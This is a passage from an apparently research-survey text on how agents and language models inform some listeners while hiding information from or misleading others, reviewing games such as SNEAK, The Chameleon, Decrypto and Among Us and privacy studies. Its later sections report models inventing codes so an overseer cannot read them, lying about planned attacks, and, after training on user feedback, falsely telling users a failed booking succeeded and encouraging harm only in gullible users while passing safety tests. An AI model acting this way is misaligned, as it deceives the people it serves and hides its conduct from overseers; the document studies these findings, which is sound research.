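The next step is to look at which wrong answers the listener gives. A listener that guesses evenly among four candidates is right in 25% of rounds and picks each distractor in 25%. If the speaker is honest in 25% of rounds and steers the listener to one particular distractor in the rest, the listener is still right in 25% of rounds, but it picks that distractor in 75%.

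*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares an agent's reports with the truth. One agent knows the value of every cell on a map and reports the values to a second agent, which can't check them and chooses first. The agents have reasons both to do well together and to outdo each other. Most of the first agent's false reports made small changes, turning a 2 into a 1 or a 1 into a 2. The second agent then chose the cells with inflated values, leaving the better ones for the first. Random errors could also have led the second agent to a worse cell, but they would not have favoured changes that benefited the first.

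A pattern of mistakes can also come from the listener, which may always favour pictures with a lot of background, whatever the speaker writes. Researchers can check this by swapping in messages from other rounds. The mistakes will stay the same if they come from the listener's habit, but change if the messages cause them.

A listener can be wrong every time without being deceived, because it may have learned the opposite meaning for each of two symbols. Researchers can test for this by retraining the same speaker without the penalty for the excluded listener's success. If the mistakes disappear, the penalty probably caused them, but if they remain, a failure to communicate is more likely.

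### A fresh listener

All these measurements concern listeners that took part in training. Researchers can find out what the messages reveal to other listeners by freezing the speaker and training a new listener on the finished protocol. Abadi and Andersen used this method to test their encryption, and Rita and colleagues used it to separate a speaker's ambiguity from a listener's misreading.

For a listener-dependent goal it makes sense to train two fresh listeners, one with the excluded listener's information and one with the intended listener's. These are idealised results for four candidates:

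| Original excluded listener | Fresh listener, excluded listener's information | Fresh listener, intended listener's information | Likely explanation |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 25% | 25% | 100% | Concealment |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | The messages say nothing about the target |
| 25% | 100% | 100% | The original listener never learned the code |
| 5% | 32% or more | 100% | The original listener was misled or had learned another code |

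A fresh listener can get the 32% in the last row just by avoiding the original listener's choice and guessing among the other three.

A fresh listener's success is evidence about the messages only if the listener outperforms a network that receives everything except the messages. Lowe and colleagues trained networks to predict an agent's action with and without its messages and found hardly any difference, because the payoffs already revealed as much as the messages did.

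A fresh listener's failure is weaker evidence than its success, because a listener that scores at chance may have been too small, or trained too briefly, to decode messages that a better one could. The test can also miss deception. If a speaker lies in 10% of rounds, a fresh listener would still reach 90% accuracy, and only a check of individual rounds would reveal the lies.

### Full marks and opposite meanings

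Success can be as hard to interpret as failure, because agents can coordinate without agreeing on what their messages mean. Kondylidis and colleagues repeated their basic experiment 1,000 times with two agents, two states and two actions. Every pair eventually earned the full reward, but the agents almost never agreed on meanings in roughly 40% of runs and almost always agreed in another 40%.

It is easy to see how this works with a switch that should be open when a light is red and closed when it is green:

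| | Signal for red | Signal for green | On hearing X | On hearing Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | X | Y | Close | Open |
| Agent B | Y | X | Open | Close |

When A sees red, it sends X, and B correctly opens the switch. When B sees red, it sends Y, and A correctly opens the switch. They communicate green equally well. Yet A would close the switch if it heard X, its own signal for red.

A newcomer can't learn this code unless it keeps track of who is speaking, since X means red when A sends it and green when B does. When a third agent joined and all three kept learning, the average reward fell and was still only 80% of the maximum after 10,000 more rounds. Pairs that shared meanings recovered completely, while many of the others ended up near chance. When three agents had all interacted from the start, they agreed on the meanings 98% of the time, and adding a fourth caused no lasting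 trouble.

The newcomer fails as an excluded listener would, although all the agents shared a reward and none of them gained from excluding it. Training a fresh listener on A's messages alone would not reveal the problem, because A uses its signals consistently and the listener could learn them perfectly. Researchers have to give the fresh listener messages from both agents, or have each agent act on its own messages, to find the problem.

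## How well do language models inform one listener without informing another?

The newcomer in Kondylidis and colleagues' game struggled because two agents had invented a code before it arrived. Language models start without a private code because they all learned English from much the same text, so an excluded listener can understand an ordinary message as easily as the intended listener can. To inform only the intended listener, a speaker needs to use knowledge that only the two of them share, like the shared memories of the pairs of friends in Clark and Schaefer's study.

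Singh and colleagues' speaker learned how its listeners differed by trial and error over millions of captions. A language model usually gets only one attempt, so it has to infer what each listener knows from the description of the situation in its prompt.

*Adversarial Language Games for Advanced Natural Language Intelligence* (Yao, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) introduced Adversarial Taboo, an early game of this kind with only one listener. An attacker knows a target word, such as "banana", and tries to get a defender to say it in conversation. The defender doesn't know the word but has one chance to guess it, so the attacker has to steer the conversation towards fruit without making its purpose obvious.

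In simulations with question-answering programs, an attacker that asked direct questions won 99.5% of games against a defender that simply answered, but only 39.7% against one that guessed the target whenever it was confident of an answer. Asking about related topics instead raised the attacker's win rate to 70.8%, and a more guarded defender lowered it to 55.7%. Yao and colleagues wrote these strategies by hand, so the simulations show how well each one works against the previous one, but not whether agents would discover them.

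### A clue for those who already know

In the party game The Chameleon, all the players see a list of words, and everyone except one player, the chameleon, knows which word is secret. Each player gives a clue to show the others that they know the word, while the chameleon, who also hears the clues, tries to blend in and work it out. *SNEAK* (Avsian and Heck, 2026) turned this game into a test with a single message.

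The speaker gets a category, a list of up to twelve words and the secret word, and writes a message of at most five words. The intended listener also gets the secret. It sees the message mixed with five decoys, which are general terms for the category, and has to pick the one that came from an informed speaker. The excluded listener sees only the list and the message, and has to guess the secret. For the secret "hat", "rabbit" is a good message because it makes sense to someone who already has a hat in mind but doesn't clearly suggest one otherwise.

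The message doesn't tell the intended listener the secret, only that the speaker knows it too. With six messages and twelve words, the score is

$$\text{utility} = \frac{p_{\text{intended}} - \frac{1}{6}}{1 - \frac{1}{6}}, \qquad \text{leakage} = \frac{p_{\text{excluded}} - \frac{1}{12}}{1 - \frac{1}{12}}, \qquad \text{score} = \text{utility} \times (1 - \text{leakage})$$

Here $p_{\text{intended}}$ is the probability that the intended listener assigns to the right message, and $p_{\text{excluded}}$ is the probability that the excluded listener assigns to the secret. Utility and leakage each count as zero if they fall below chance.

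A message that fits only the secret has a leakage of 1 and scores 0. If a message fits three of the twelve words, the excluded listener has a one-in-three chance of guessing the secret, so leakage is 0.27 and the score can reach 0.73. A message that fits all twelve has a leakage of 0, but the intended listener can't tell the secret from the decoys. Like Abadi and Andersen's loss function, the score rewards hiding the secret from the excluded listener but not misleading that listener.

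The table gives averages on a scale from 0 to 100. Avsian and Heck scored each message separately before averaging, so the last column isn't the product of the other two.

| Source of the message | Utility | Leakage | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random word | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Synonym of the category | 31 | 8 | 28 |
| Synonym of the secret | 76 | 71 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63 | 50 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88 | 69 | 22 |
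| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99 | 75 | 24 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92 | 59 | 35 |
| People, best of three messages | 91 | 34 | 59 |

Most models wrote clues that both listeners understood, such as "fetch" for "dog". Only two of the nine, Gemma 3 and Llama 4 Scout, scored higher than a program that just gave a synonym of the category.

Extra computation didn't always help. When GPT-5.4 reasoned before answering, its utility rose from 63 to 84, but its leakage also rose from 50 to 68, and its score hardly changed. When Gemma 3 wrote one clue and then based a second clue on it, its leakage fell from 59 to 26 and its utility from 92 to 63, and its score rose from 35 to 41.

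People did much better than any model, but the comparison favours them. Each model wrote one message for each of 1,394 secrets. For the human score, three people each wrote a message for 117 of these secrets, and Avsian and Heck counted only the best of the three. On a stricter measure, which requires the intended listener's first choice to be right and the excluded listener's to be wrong, people succeeded 54.7% of the time. If the three messages succeeded or failed independently, a success rate of only 23% per message, the same as DeepSeek-V3.2's, would produce this result, because $1 - (1 - 0.232)^3 \approx 0.547$. Some secrets are probably harder for everyone, so the human rate per message is likely to be higher than 23%, but we can't tell how much higher from a best-of-three score.

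The models and the people also received different instructions. The models were prompted to "strongly hint at the secret word" and to distinguish it from the other candidates, while the people were warned not to make the answer obvious to someone seeing the list for the first time. A model that followed its prompt closely would therefore leak more.

### Worse than saying nothing

The wording of that prompt can't be the whole explanation, because models also reveal too much in the full game. Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025), in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, had groups of four models play The Chameleon with lists of 16 words. Each player says one word in turn, and then they vote on who the chameleon is, the one player who doesn't know the secret word. The informed players win only if they catch the chameleon and it then fails to guess the secret word.

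The informed players could win 23% of games without using the secret. If they agreed to say the same empty word and vote for whoever spoke first, they would catch the chameleon a quarter of the time, and it would then guess the secret wrong 15 times out of 16. The models won between 0% and 11% of games. When GPT-5 played every role, the informed players caught the chameleon in 64% of games, but it guessed the secret every time. Among GPT-4.1 players, the first informed player's word was enough for the chameleon to find the secret about 85% of the time.

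A coordinated group can do better than saying nothing by gradually narrowing the list of words. Suppose there are four players and 15 words. The first clue fits 12 words, including the secret, and the next three clues narrow these to nine, six and three. The chameleon has to rule out three words on its turn without knowing the secret, so it may rule out the secret and expose itself. If exposed, it still has to guess among three words. Karabag and colleagues prove a general bound that guarantees the informed players win at least 33% of these games. Like the 23% baseline, this strategy requires players to agree on it beforehand, which the models had no chance to do.

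Telling the models to be cryptic helped little. With this instruction, Llama 3.1 70B reduced a caught chameleon's success at guessing the secret from 86% to 68%, but the informed players also caught the chameleon half as often, so their win rate rose only from 6% to 7%. The researchers then changed the model's internal state directly. They computed the difference between its average states under instructions to reveal more and to reveal less, and added a multiple of that difference while the model chose its word. A caught chameleon then guessed the secret 48% of the time, and the informed players won 11% of games. But the vaguer clues were also less useful to the informed players, who caught the chameleon in only 21% of games, slightly less often than if they had voted at random.

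When Llama was given no instruction, its internal state was close to its state when told to reveal a medium amount of information. Karabag and colleagues suggest that models try to balance revealing information against concealing it, but underestimate how much others can infer.

### A turn of Decrypto

The intended listeners in The Chameleon already know the secret, but in the board game Decrypto the intended listener has to learn something new every turn. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) adapts the game for one speaker (the encoder) and two listeners, the intended one (the decoder) and the excluded one (the interceptor).

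Before the game, the encoder and decoder see four numbered keywords, such as 1 star, 2 jazz, 3 thunder and 4 plane. The interceptor never sees them. A turn goes like this:

1. The encoder draws a code of three different digits, such as 2-3-4.
2. It gives one public hint for each digit, in order: "bass", "Zeus", "takeoff".
3. The decoder and the interceptor guess the code independently.
4. Everyone sees the code and both guesses, and the hints go on a public list under their digits.

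The interceptor wins if it guesses correctly twice or the decoder guesses wrong twice. The encoder and decoder win if neither happens within eight turns.

In the first turn, the interceptor can only guess at random among 24 codes. But if the hints for digit 3 have been "lightning" and "Zeus", it will soon connect anything stormy with that digit. The keywords work as a shared key, and each hint reveals a little more about them, so a good encoder keeps varying the associations it uses. In another turn with the same keywords, Lupu and colleagues encode 4-1-3 as "two", "clone" and "AC/DC". "Two" refers to the dimensions of a geometric plane, "clone" to the website GitHub, where programmers both clone and star projects, and "AC/DC" to the band that recorded "Thunderstruck".

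The researchers express the encoder's goal as

$$U = \beta \log P_{\text{intended}} + \varepsilon \log(1 - P_{\text{excluded}})$$

where $P_{\text{intended}}$ is the probability that a listener who takes the hints literally finds the code, $P_{\text{excluded}}$ is the same probability for the interceptor, and $\beta$ and $\varepsilon$ are the importance of avoiding each kind of failure in that turn. Suppose both weights are 1, and the encoder can choose between obvious hints, with probabilities of 90% and 60%, and subtle ones, with probabilities of 70% and 20%. The subtle hints are better, with a value of −0.58 compared with −1.02. In the last turn, if the interceptor hasn't yet guessed a code, one correct guess won't lose the game. Then $\varepsilon$ is 0 and the obvious hints are better.

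If a hint fits two keywords, a good decoder leans towards the one the interceptor is less likely to connect with the hint, because the encoder presumably avoided hints that gave the code away. The decoder therefore has to consider what the encoder believes about the interceptor.

### Reading people's hints

Pairs of people played ten games with Llama 3.1 70B as the interceptor. Lupu and colleagues then replayed these games with the same human hints but a different decoder or interceptor:

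| Replacement player | Pair's win rate when it decodes | Pair's win rate when it intercepts |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (original games) | 40% | 40% |
| Claude 3.7 with extended thinking | 17% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3% | 47% |
| GloVe | 0% | 20% |

The models understood people's hints less well than another person did. They did better as interceptors, but the two strongest only matched the win rate of GloVe, a table of numbers that records how similar words are. The researchers combined GloVe with a simple rule for matching new hints to old ones. There were only ten games, so a win rate of 20% means that the human pair won twice.

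When the models played among themselves, the interceptor won most games, and Lupu and colleagues conclude that the models were much weaker at hinting than at intercepting. They tried 625 combinations of prompts with two Llama models, but this made little difference.

The best pairs were simple programs that shared a word table. The encoder picked a hint at random from the nouns most similar to a keyword, leaving out any that were closer to another keyword. The decoder therefore always identified the keyword, even when the link was too weak for the interceptor to detect. This stopped working when the programs used different tables. "Oil" is the 50th most similar noun to "fire" in GloVe, but isn't among the top thousand in another table, Word2Vec. The method depends on a private shared table, which a speaker doesn't have with a stranger.

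### What does the interceptor know?

Lupu and colleagues also tested whether models keep track of what other players know. They adapted a classic experiment in which a child finds pencils in a sweet box and must say what another child would expect to find there. The model playing interceptor guessed the keywords. In separate prompts, the researchers then revealed the keywords and asked the model what it had thought they were before, or what another interceptor would think they were.

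Most models recognised that a player without the answer couldn't know the real keywords. But no model matched its own original guess more than 10% of the time. This is a demanding standard, because the model had to reconstruct that guess without being able to look back at it.

In a test more relevant to choosing hints, the researchers asked the encoder to predict the interceptor's guess after the hints had been given. The interceptor was right in about 52% of turns, but every model except Llama 3.1 70B predicted that it would be right nearly every time, even in the first turn, when it could only guess. Stressing in the prompt that the interceptor didn't know the keywords made no difference. An encoder that expects nearly every hint to give the code away can't use its predictions to choose a safer one.

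Llama's individual predictions were less accurate than those of the other models, but accuracy is misleading here because a speaker that always predicts the correct code will be right in about 52% of turns without modeling the interceptor.

These results come from models of 2024 and 2025. The 2026 conference version of *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* reached the same conclusions and compared the models' mistakes with those of children under five. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, still relies on Decrypto's findings. There are signs of progress elsewhere. The LessWrong post *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* repeated part of a 2023 test of whether models can track who knows what in a group conversation, and found that newer models had improved substantially.

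### A code that similar models can guess

Models can also invent a private code if someone asks them to. In one experiment from *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, a speaker and a listener saw the same ten pictures. The prompt told the speaker to invent a language that the listener would understand and an overseer wouldn't. In one version the listener received the speaker's dictionary. In the other it had to invent its own from the same pictures. The overseer saw the pictures and the message, but didn't know that the speaker was using a code. These are the results when GPT-4o played all three roles, with a chance level of 10%:

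| Pictures | Listener has the dictionary | Listener invents its own | Overseer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flags | 98% | 71% | 53% |
| Everyday photographs | 97% | 60% | 48% |
| Geometric objects | 85% | 56% | 25% |

With the dictionary, the listener decoded nearly everything. The overseer still did much better than chance, so the codes only partly concealed the target. Many of the codes were made of shortened English words. One model described a person hitting a baseball outdoors as "Hum-Neb-Act-Hit-Out-Vel-Kri", where "Hum", "Hit" and "Out" are easy to guess.

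Without the dictionary, the listener seems to have relied on being the same model as the speaker, since it tended to invent a similar code. When Qwen2-VL had to understand GPT-4o's messages about photographs without the dictionary, it succeeded only 15% of the time, compared with 13% when it was the overseer.

A GPT-4o overseer that knew about the code could presumably invent its own dictionary, as the listener does. On flags, this would raise its success from 53% to about 71%, and the intended listener would lose its advantage. So unless the speaker shares its dictionary with the listener, the secrecy depends on the overseer not realising there is a code.

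### One person's data, several recipients

An assistant with access to someone's email, calendar and medical records has legitimate reasons to inform some people and not others. If it is arranging sick leave, for example, the clinic needs the diagnosis but the manager needs only the dates. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), the theory of contextual integrity defines privacy by whether a flow of information is appropriate to its context. Under this definition, telling the clinic the diagnosis is appropriate, but telling the manager would be a leak.

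This selective disclosure is easier than The Chameleon in one way, because the assistant can usually write to each person separately and leave facts out instead of hinting at them. It still has to recognise which facts to leave out, and models often fail to do so. *Loyal Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-4 revealed private information in inappropriate contexts 39% of the time on an earlier test called ConfAIde. PrivacyLens, which also examines what agents do with their tools, found substantial leakage even when prompts emphasised privacy.

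*Capable but Careless* (2026) studies agents that operate a computer. In one of its test modes, Anthropic's Opus model leaked information in 42.9% of the tasks it completed and its Sonnet model in 80.0%. These rates exclude refused tasks, because an agent that refused everything would otherwise score 0%. If an agent refuses 50 of 100 tasks and leaks in 20 of the others, it leaks in 20% of all tasks but 40% of those it completes. ConfAIde used different tasks, so we can't tell from its 39% whether models have improved or worsened since.

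Three simple prompts each reduced leakage for every model in the study. One had the agent list the recipient and the norms that applied to that person before writing anything. Two of the three didn't make the output less helpful, while the most restrictive one made it somewhat less detailed. These prompts only had to get the agent to omit facts, which doesn't require guessing what a listener will infer from a clue, as being cryptic in The Chameleon does.

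Training can also help. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) trained models to reason about what is appropriate to share, using only about 700 artificial examples. The models disclosed substantially less inappropriate information and performed their tasks as well as before. The improvement carried over to PrivacyLens, so the models had learned more than the details of those examples. *PrivAct* (2026) reports a better balance between privacy and helpfulness after training several agents with a reward that depends on leakage. Its method requires access to a model's weights, which customers of a closed model don't normally have.

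A simple reward for such training would add points for facts the recipient needs and subtract points for facts that should stay private. Like a listener-dependent reward, it would favour a selective speaker, but it depends on the facts stated in the message, not on what a listener infers from it. The sentence "She has an appointment at the cancer clinic on Tuesday" states no diagnosis, but most managers would infer one. Similarly, if the assistant says that healthy employees are well but declines to comment on sick ones, the manager will soon realise that a refusal means the employee is sick.

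The task is harder still when the recipient wants to exploit what it learns. *Loyal Agents* concerns opponents who probe an assistant for information they can use against the person it represents. Suppose that person has to sell a flat before moving in June. If the assistant mentions the move, which may seem appropriate, the buyer learns the deadline and can hold out for a lower price.

### Models in place of listeners

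Most of these scores depend on models that stand in for human listeners. In *SNEAK*, Avsian and Heck used three models, each playing both listeners, and compared their answers with those of five people per item. The models' answers matched the most common human answer on 88.9% of items for the intended listener, but on only 66.7% for the excluded one. The correlation between the models' probabilities and the share of people who chose the same answer was 0.61 for utility and 0.39 for leakage. The three models ranked speakers in much the same order, but this doesn't show that people would rank the speakers that way.

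Leakage also depends on who is listening. In the comparison with people, a single person found the secret 44.6% of the time, while the most common answer among five people was right 68.4% of the time. A message that is fairly safe from one eavesdropper may therefore be unsafe from a group. In Karabag and colleagues' experiment, when Qwen3 models were the informed players, a caught Qwen3 chameleon guessed the secret correctly 71% of the time, and a caught GPT-5 chameleon did so 91% of the time.

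A model can also overestimate what people will understand. When GPT-4o described flags in its covert language, another instance of GPT-4o without the dictionary identified 53% of them, while 15 people identified 31%. In Decrypto, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 was the strongest language model when models played one another, but when it had to decode people's hints, it lost every game and did worse than GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.

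A safer evaluation would measure utility with a message's intended readers and leakage with the most capable listener likely to see it. A manager who skims an email about sick leave may miss a clue to the diagnosis, but a model that later searches the same mailbox may find it.

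## Do language models mislead the listeners whom it pays to mislead?

*SNEAK* gives a speaker nothing extra for misleading the excluded listener, and Decrypto gives it very little, since an interceptor that guesses at random is already wrong 23 times out of 24. In other experiments, language models have more to gain from a listener's false belief. Some assign the model a role that it can hardly play honestly, such as a killer hiding among innocent players. Others train the model on an audience's reactions without assigning it such a role. These training experiments are better evidence of whether a model starts to mislead people without being asked.

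### Impostors who stay vague

In the video game *Among Us*, most players are crewmates with tasks to finish, and one or more are impostors who try to kill them unnoticed. When someone reports a body, the survivors discuss what they saw and vote on whom to eject. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, copies of Llama 3.2, a model from 2024, played 1,100 text-only games in groups of four to eight.

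Another model, Gemini, sorted the deceptive remarks by type. An impostor that has just killed someone in the electrical room falsifies if it claims to have been in the medical bay, conceals if it mentions only the tasks it finished, and equivocates if it says that it was near the storage room but didn't really see anything. Equivocation made up 91.2% of the deceptive remarks, falsification 2.2% and concealment 0.7%. The rest were missing or unclassifiable.

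The number of equivocations, or vague statements, in a game made no difference to the odds of winning, and neither falsification nor concealment had a statistically significant effect. Impostors won more often than crewmates, but the number of impostors affected the outcome far more than how much anyone talked.

Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections. The paper interprets this as a response to suspicion, but those games also have more meetings, and so more remarks of every kind. Equivocation was also the most common label for crewmates, who had no crime to hide, so some of it may just be Llama 3.2's usual style. The labels themselves are uncertain too. Gemini's labels matched those of human coders on 86% of a sample of 50 remarks, but high agreement is easy to reach when one category covers nine remarks in ten.

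### Announcing one attack and making another

Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, had 20 copies of GPT-5 mini compete in a game about resources. Each agent builds factories and soldiers, which use up a shared environment, and everyone loses if the environment runs out. In each turn, an agent can attack one neighbour. It can also announce to its neighbours whom, if anyone, it will attack next. The researchers compared each announcement with what the agent did in the following turn:

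| Announcement | Next turn | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | No attack | Honest |
| Attack on A | Attack on A | Honest |
| Attack on A | No attack | Lie (bluff) |
| Attack on A | Attack on B | Lie (diversion) |
| No attack | Attack on A | Lie (backstab) |

By this count, 44% of announcements were lies when the prompt gave no permission to lie, and 65% when it did. Most of the increase came from diversions, which rose from 17% to 34% of announcements. Backstabs stayed between about 0.4% and 2%, although this share also depends on how often agents promised peace.

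The method can't distinguish a lie from a change of plan. An attack succeeds only if the attacker has more soldiers than its target, and agents can see their neighbours' soldiers at the start of each turn. Suppose an agent honestly announces an attack on A, and A then doubles its army. If the agent calls off the attack, it counts as having bluffed, and if it attacks B instead, its announcement counts as a diversion. The 44% figure therefore probably overstates deliberate lying, but it is hard to tell by how much.

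The rise to 65% is better evidence, because plans can change with or without permission to lie. But the permission may also have worked as a suggestion. Researchers could separate lies from changed plans by asking each agent privately, when it makes its announcement, what it intends to do.

### Deceiving without words

Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, moved *Among Us* into the 3D world of Minecraft, where two impostors and six crewmates could walk and attack as well as talk. The researchers distinguished 23 kinds of deceptive act and used a language model to label them in the game records.

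Across 192 games, impostor victories correlated most strongly with considering witnesses before killing (0.43) and fleeing afterwards (0.41). Among verbal acts, turning a target's own words against it had the strongest correlation (0.21), while inventing an alibi had almost none.

Some of this follows from the rules. Impostors win once the surviving crewmates no longer outnumber them, so each kill brings them closer to victory whether or not it deceives anyone. Pretending to do a crewmate's task is a clearer case of deception, because its main use is to look innocent. In a tournament between 12 models, the three most successful impostors pretended 12.6 times per game on average, against 1.9 for the three least successful. But in the 192 earlier games, which used only two models, pretending had almost no association with winning (−0.07). The better models may have won for other reasons. One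 of the top three, Kimi K2.5, relied more on false statements than on pretending to do tasks.

### What an assigned role can show

An impostor has to mislead other players to play well, so a model's lies in that role reveal little about its ordinary conduct, just as a bluff at poker reveals little about a person's. These games can show which methods a model uses to deceive when its role requires it, and how well those methods work. A model that doesn't lie as an impostor isn't necessarily honest, because it may be bad at inventing alibis.

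Even the success rate depends partly on the software around the model. When Ahn and colleagues changed how the crewmates remembered events and planned ahead, the impostors' win rate fell from 60% to 25%, although GPT-4.1 mini played every role in both cases. The researchers therefore present their results as measures of deception within the game and leave open how far the results apply to conversation with people.

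They also compared prompts that explained deceptive tactics and gave worked examples to prompts that gave only the rules and the role. The impostors' win rates did not differ significantly between the two, so the models seem to have needed little instruction in deception.

Bhandary and colleagues' game comes closer to testing a tendency to mislead, because agents without permission to lie were not assigned the role of deceiver. But they still knew they were rivals in a contest. A stronger test would remove the contest, change only the model's reward for a listener's reaction, and see whether the model starts to mislead.

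### Learning from a thumbs-up

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took Llama 3 8B, a model with safety training, and trained it further on the reactions of simulated users, most of them played by the same model. Conversations that especially pleased the user got a thumbs-up, and those that especially displeased the user got a thumbs-down. Each round of training made the model more likely to produce replies like those that got a thumbs-up. The reward included no term for deception. The researchers mainly compared the trained model with the same model before this training.

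In one setting, the user asks the model to book a ticket, and the booking system returns an error that only the model can see. Users tended to react badly when told of an error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, the user tells a chatbot therapist that they want to steal, take drugs or hurt someone, and rewards it for approving, which the model learned to do. Such harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

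Most people wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging them to steal, so the researchers then made only some users, the exploitable ones, react this way. The model received a short description of each user, which implied that exploitable users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

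The researchers got the same result when the descriptions did not present the exploitable users as gullible, so the model does not need such an obvious hint about whom to target. It only needs some clue that correlates with a user's reactions.

The researchers simulated the users' reactions and admit that these weren't realistic in every setting, but they argue that a small minority of real users with such reactions would be enough. They found similar increases in harmful behaviour in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. They also cite a study with real people by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which training on human feedback taught models to convince people that wrong answers were right. That study looked at misleading annotators in general, not at singling out the most exploitable ones.

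The model's written reasoning usually justified the harmful replies as good for the user, and quite often included a willingness to manipulate the user for that purpose. Williams and colleagues don't treat this as proof of intent, because such reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply.

### A listener-dependent reward that nobody wrote

Everyone in this experiment earned the model its reward in the same way, by giving a thumbs-up. The reward became listener-dependent because users differed in what they approved of. Let $p$ be the share of gullible users, $m_I$ the reply the model gives an independent user, and $m_G$ the reply it gives a gullible one. If $R_I$ and $R_G$ are the probabilities that each kind of user approves, the average reward is

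$$\bar{R} = (1-p)\,R_I(m_I) + p\,R_G(m_G)$$

Here is an example with invented numbers, in which 2% of users are gullible:

| What the model does | Approval from independent users | Approval from gullible users | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 80% | 30% | 79.0% |
| Encourages everyone | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Encourages only gullible users | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

Sound advice raises the reward with independent users and lowers it with gullible ones. If the model can tell them apart, it can maximise the reward from each group separately. The share $p$ of gullible users affects how often the model learns from them, but not which reply pleases them most, so the model can learn to mislead them even if they are a tiny minority.

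If the model had to give everyone the same reply, it would do far better by giving sound advice. The independent users would then protect the gullible ones, as investors protect a rival firm in Farrell and Gibbons's one-sided discipline. A chatbot talks to each user privately, so gullible users lose this protection. It also doesn't have to find one message that works for one listener and fails for another, which was difficult for Singh and colleagues' speaker.

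### Why the averages look fine

In this example, targeting gullible users raises average approval by only 1.2 percentage points compared with giving everyone sound advice. The model gives harmful replies in 2% of conversations overall but in every conversation with a gullible user. If a safety test doesn't include the clue that identifies these users, it will find no harmful replies.

Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. When 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model scored no differently from the original. Even when all users were exploitable, the scores often didn't change.

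Common remedies had mixed results. The researchers added ordinary safety examples to the training data, up to 75% of the total, but this did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy setting. It did improve the model's benchmark scores, which made the model look safer than it was.

They also had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

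### Persuading a majority

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, each model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. The model then learned to imitate the version the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments.

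The researchers tested each trained model against its untrained version on 1,024 new items per task. They also had GPT-4o check each message against the original description or article. These are the results for text feedback:

| Task | Model | Comparisons won against untrained model | Problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
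| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases. For example, a pitch for a watch case praised its soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. Simulated customers couldn't check the claim, just as users in the booking experiment couldn't see the error.

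The increases are less dramatic than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, from 2.28% to 2.41% of sales pitches. Under the same method, Qwen had the largest relative increase in misrepresentation in sales pitches, 57%, but this was a rise from 0.91% to 1.43%, or from about 9 pitches to 15. Qwen's social media posts are stronger evidence, since the number with false information rose from about 17 to 49.

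False claims also can't explain most of the models' success in sales. Llama's pitches won 55.9% of their comparisons, 5.9 points more than half, while the share with a misrepresentation rose by only 0.3 points. Even if every additional false pitch had turned a loss into a win, the other 5.6 points would need a different explanation, such as livelier writing. People also preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the training made the model more persuasive to real readers, but this doesn't show that they preferred the false claims.

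El and Zou compare the trained models with untrained ones. A model trained on randomly chosen versions would be a useful additional control, because fine-tuning a small model on its own writing might increase errors regardless of what the audience prefers.

All 20 people saw the same messages, so the model could not target anyone. But the majority rule made some listeners matter more than others. A pitch that misleads 11 customers and annoys the other nine counts as much as one that all 20 prefer. Customers who see through a false claim affect the training only if enough of them do to change the majority.

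### Training for the deceiver's side

The rules of a social deduction game can make a player's reward depend on which listener understands a message. If an impostor's side earns a point for winning, the impostor's reward rises when its partner understands a hint and falls when a crewmate does. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to such games in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

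*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) describes a training environment that can reward particular players, roles or sides. It trains models to infer hidden information and to influence the group's decisions.

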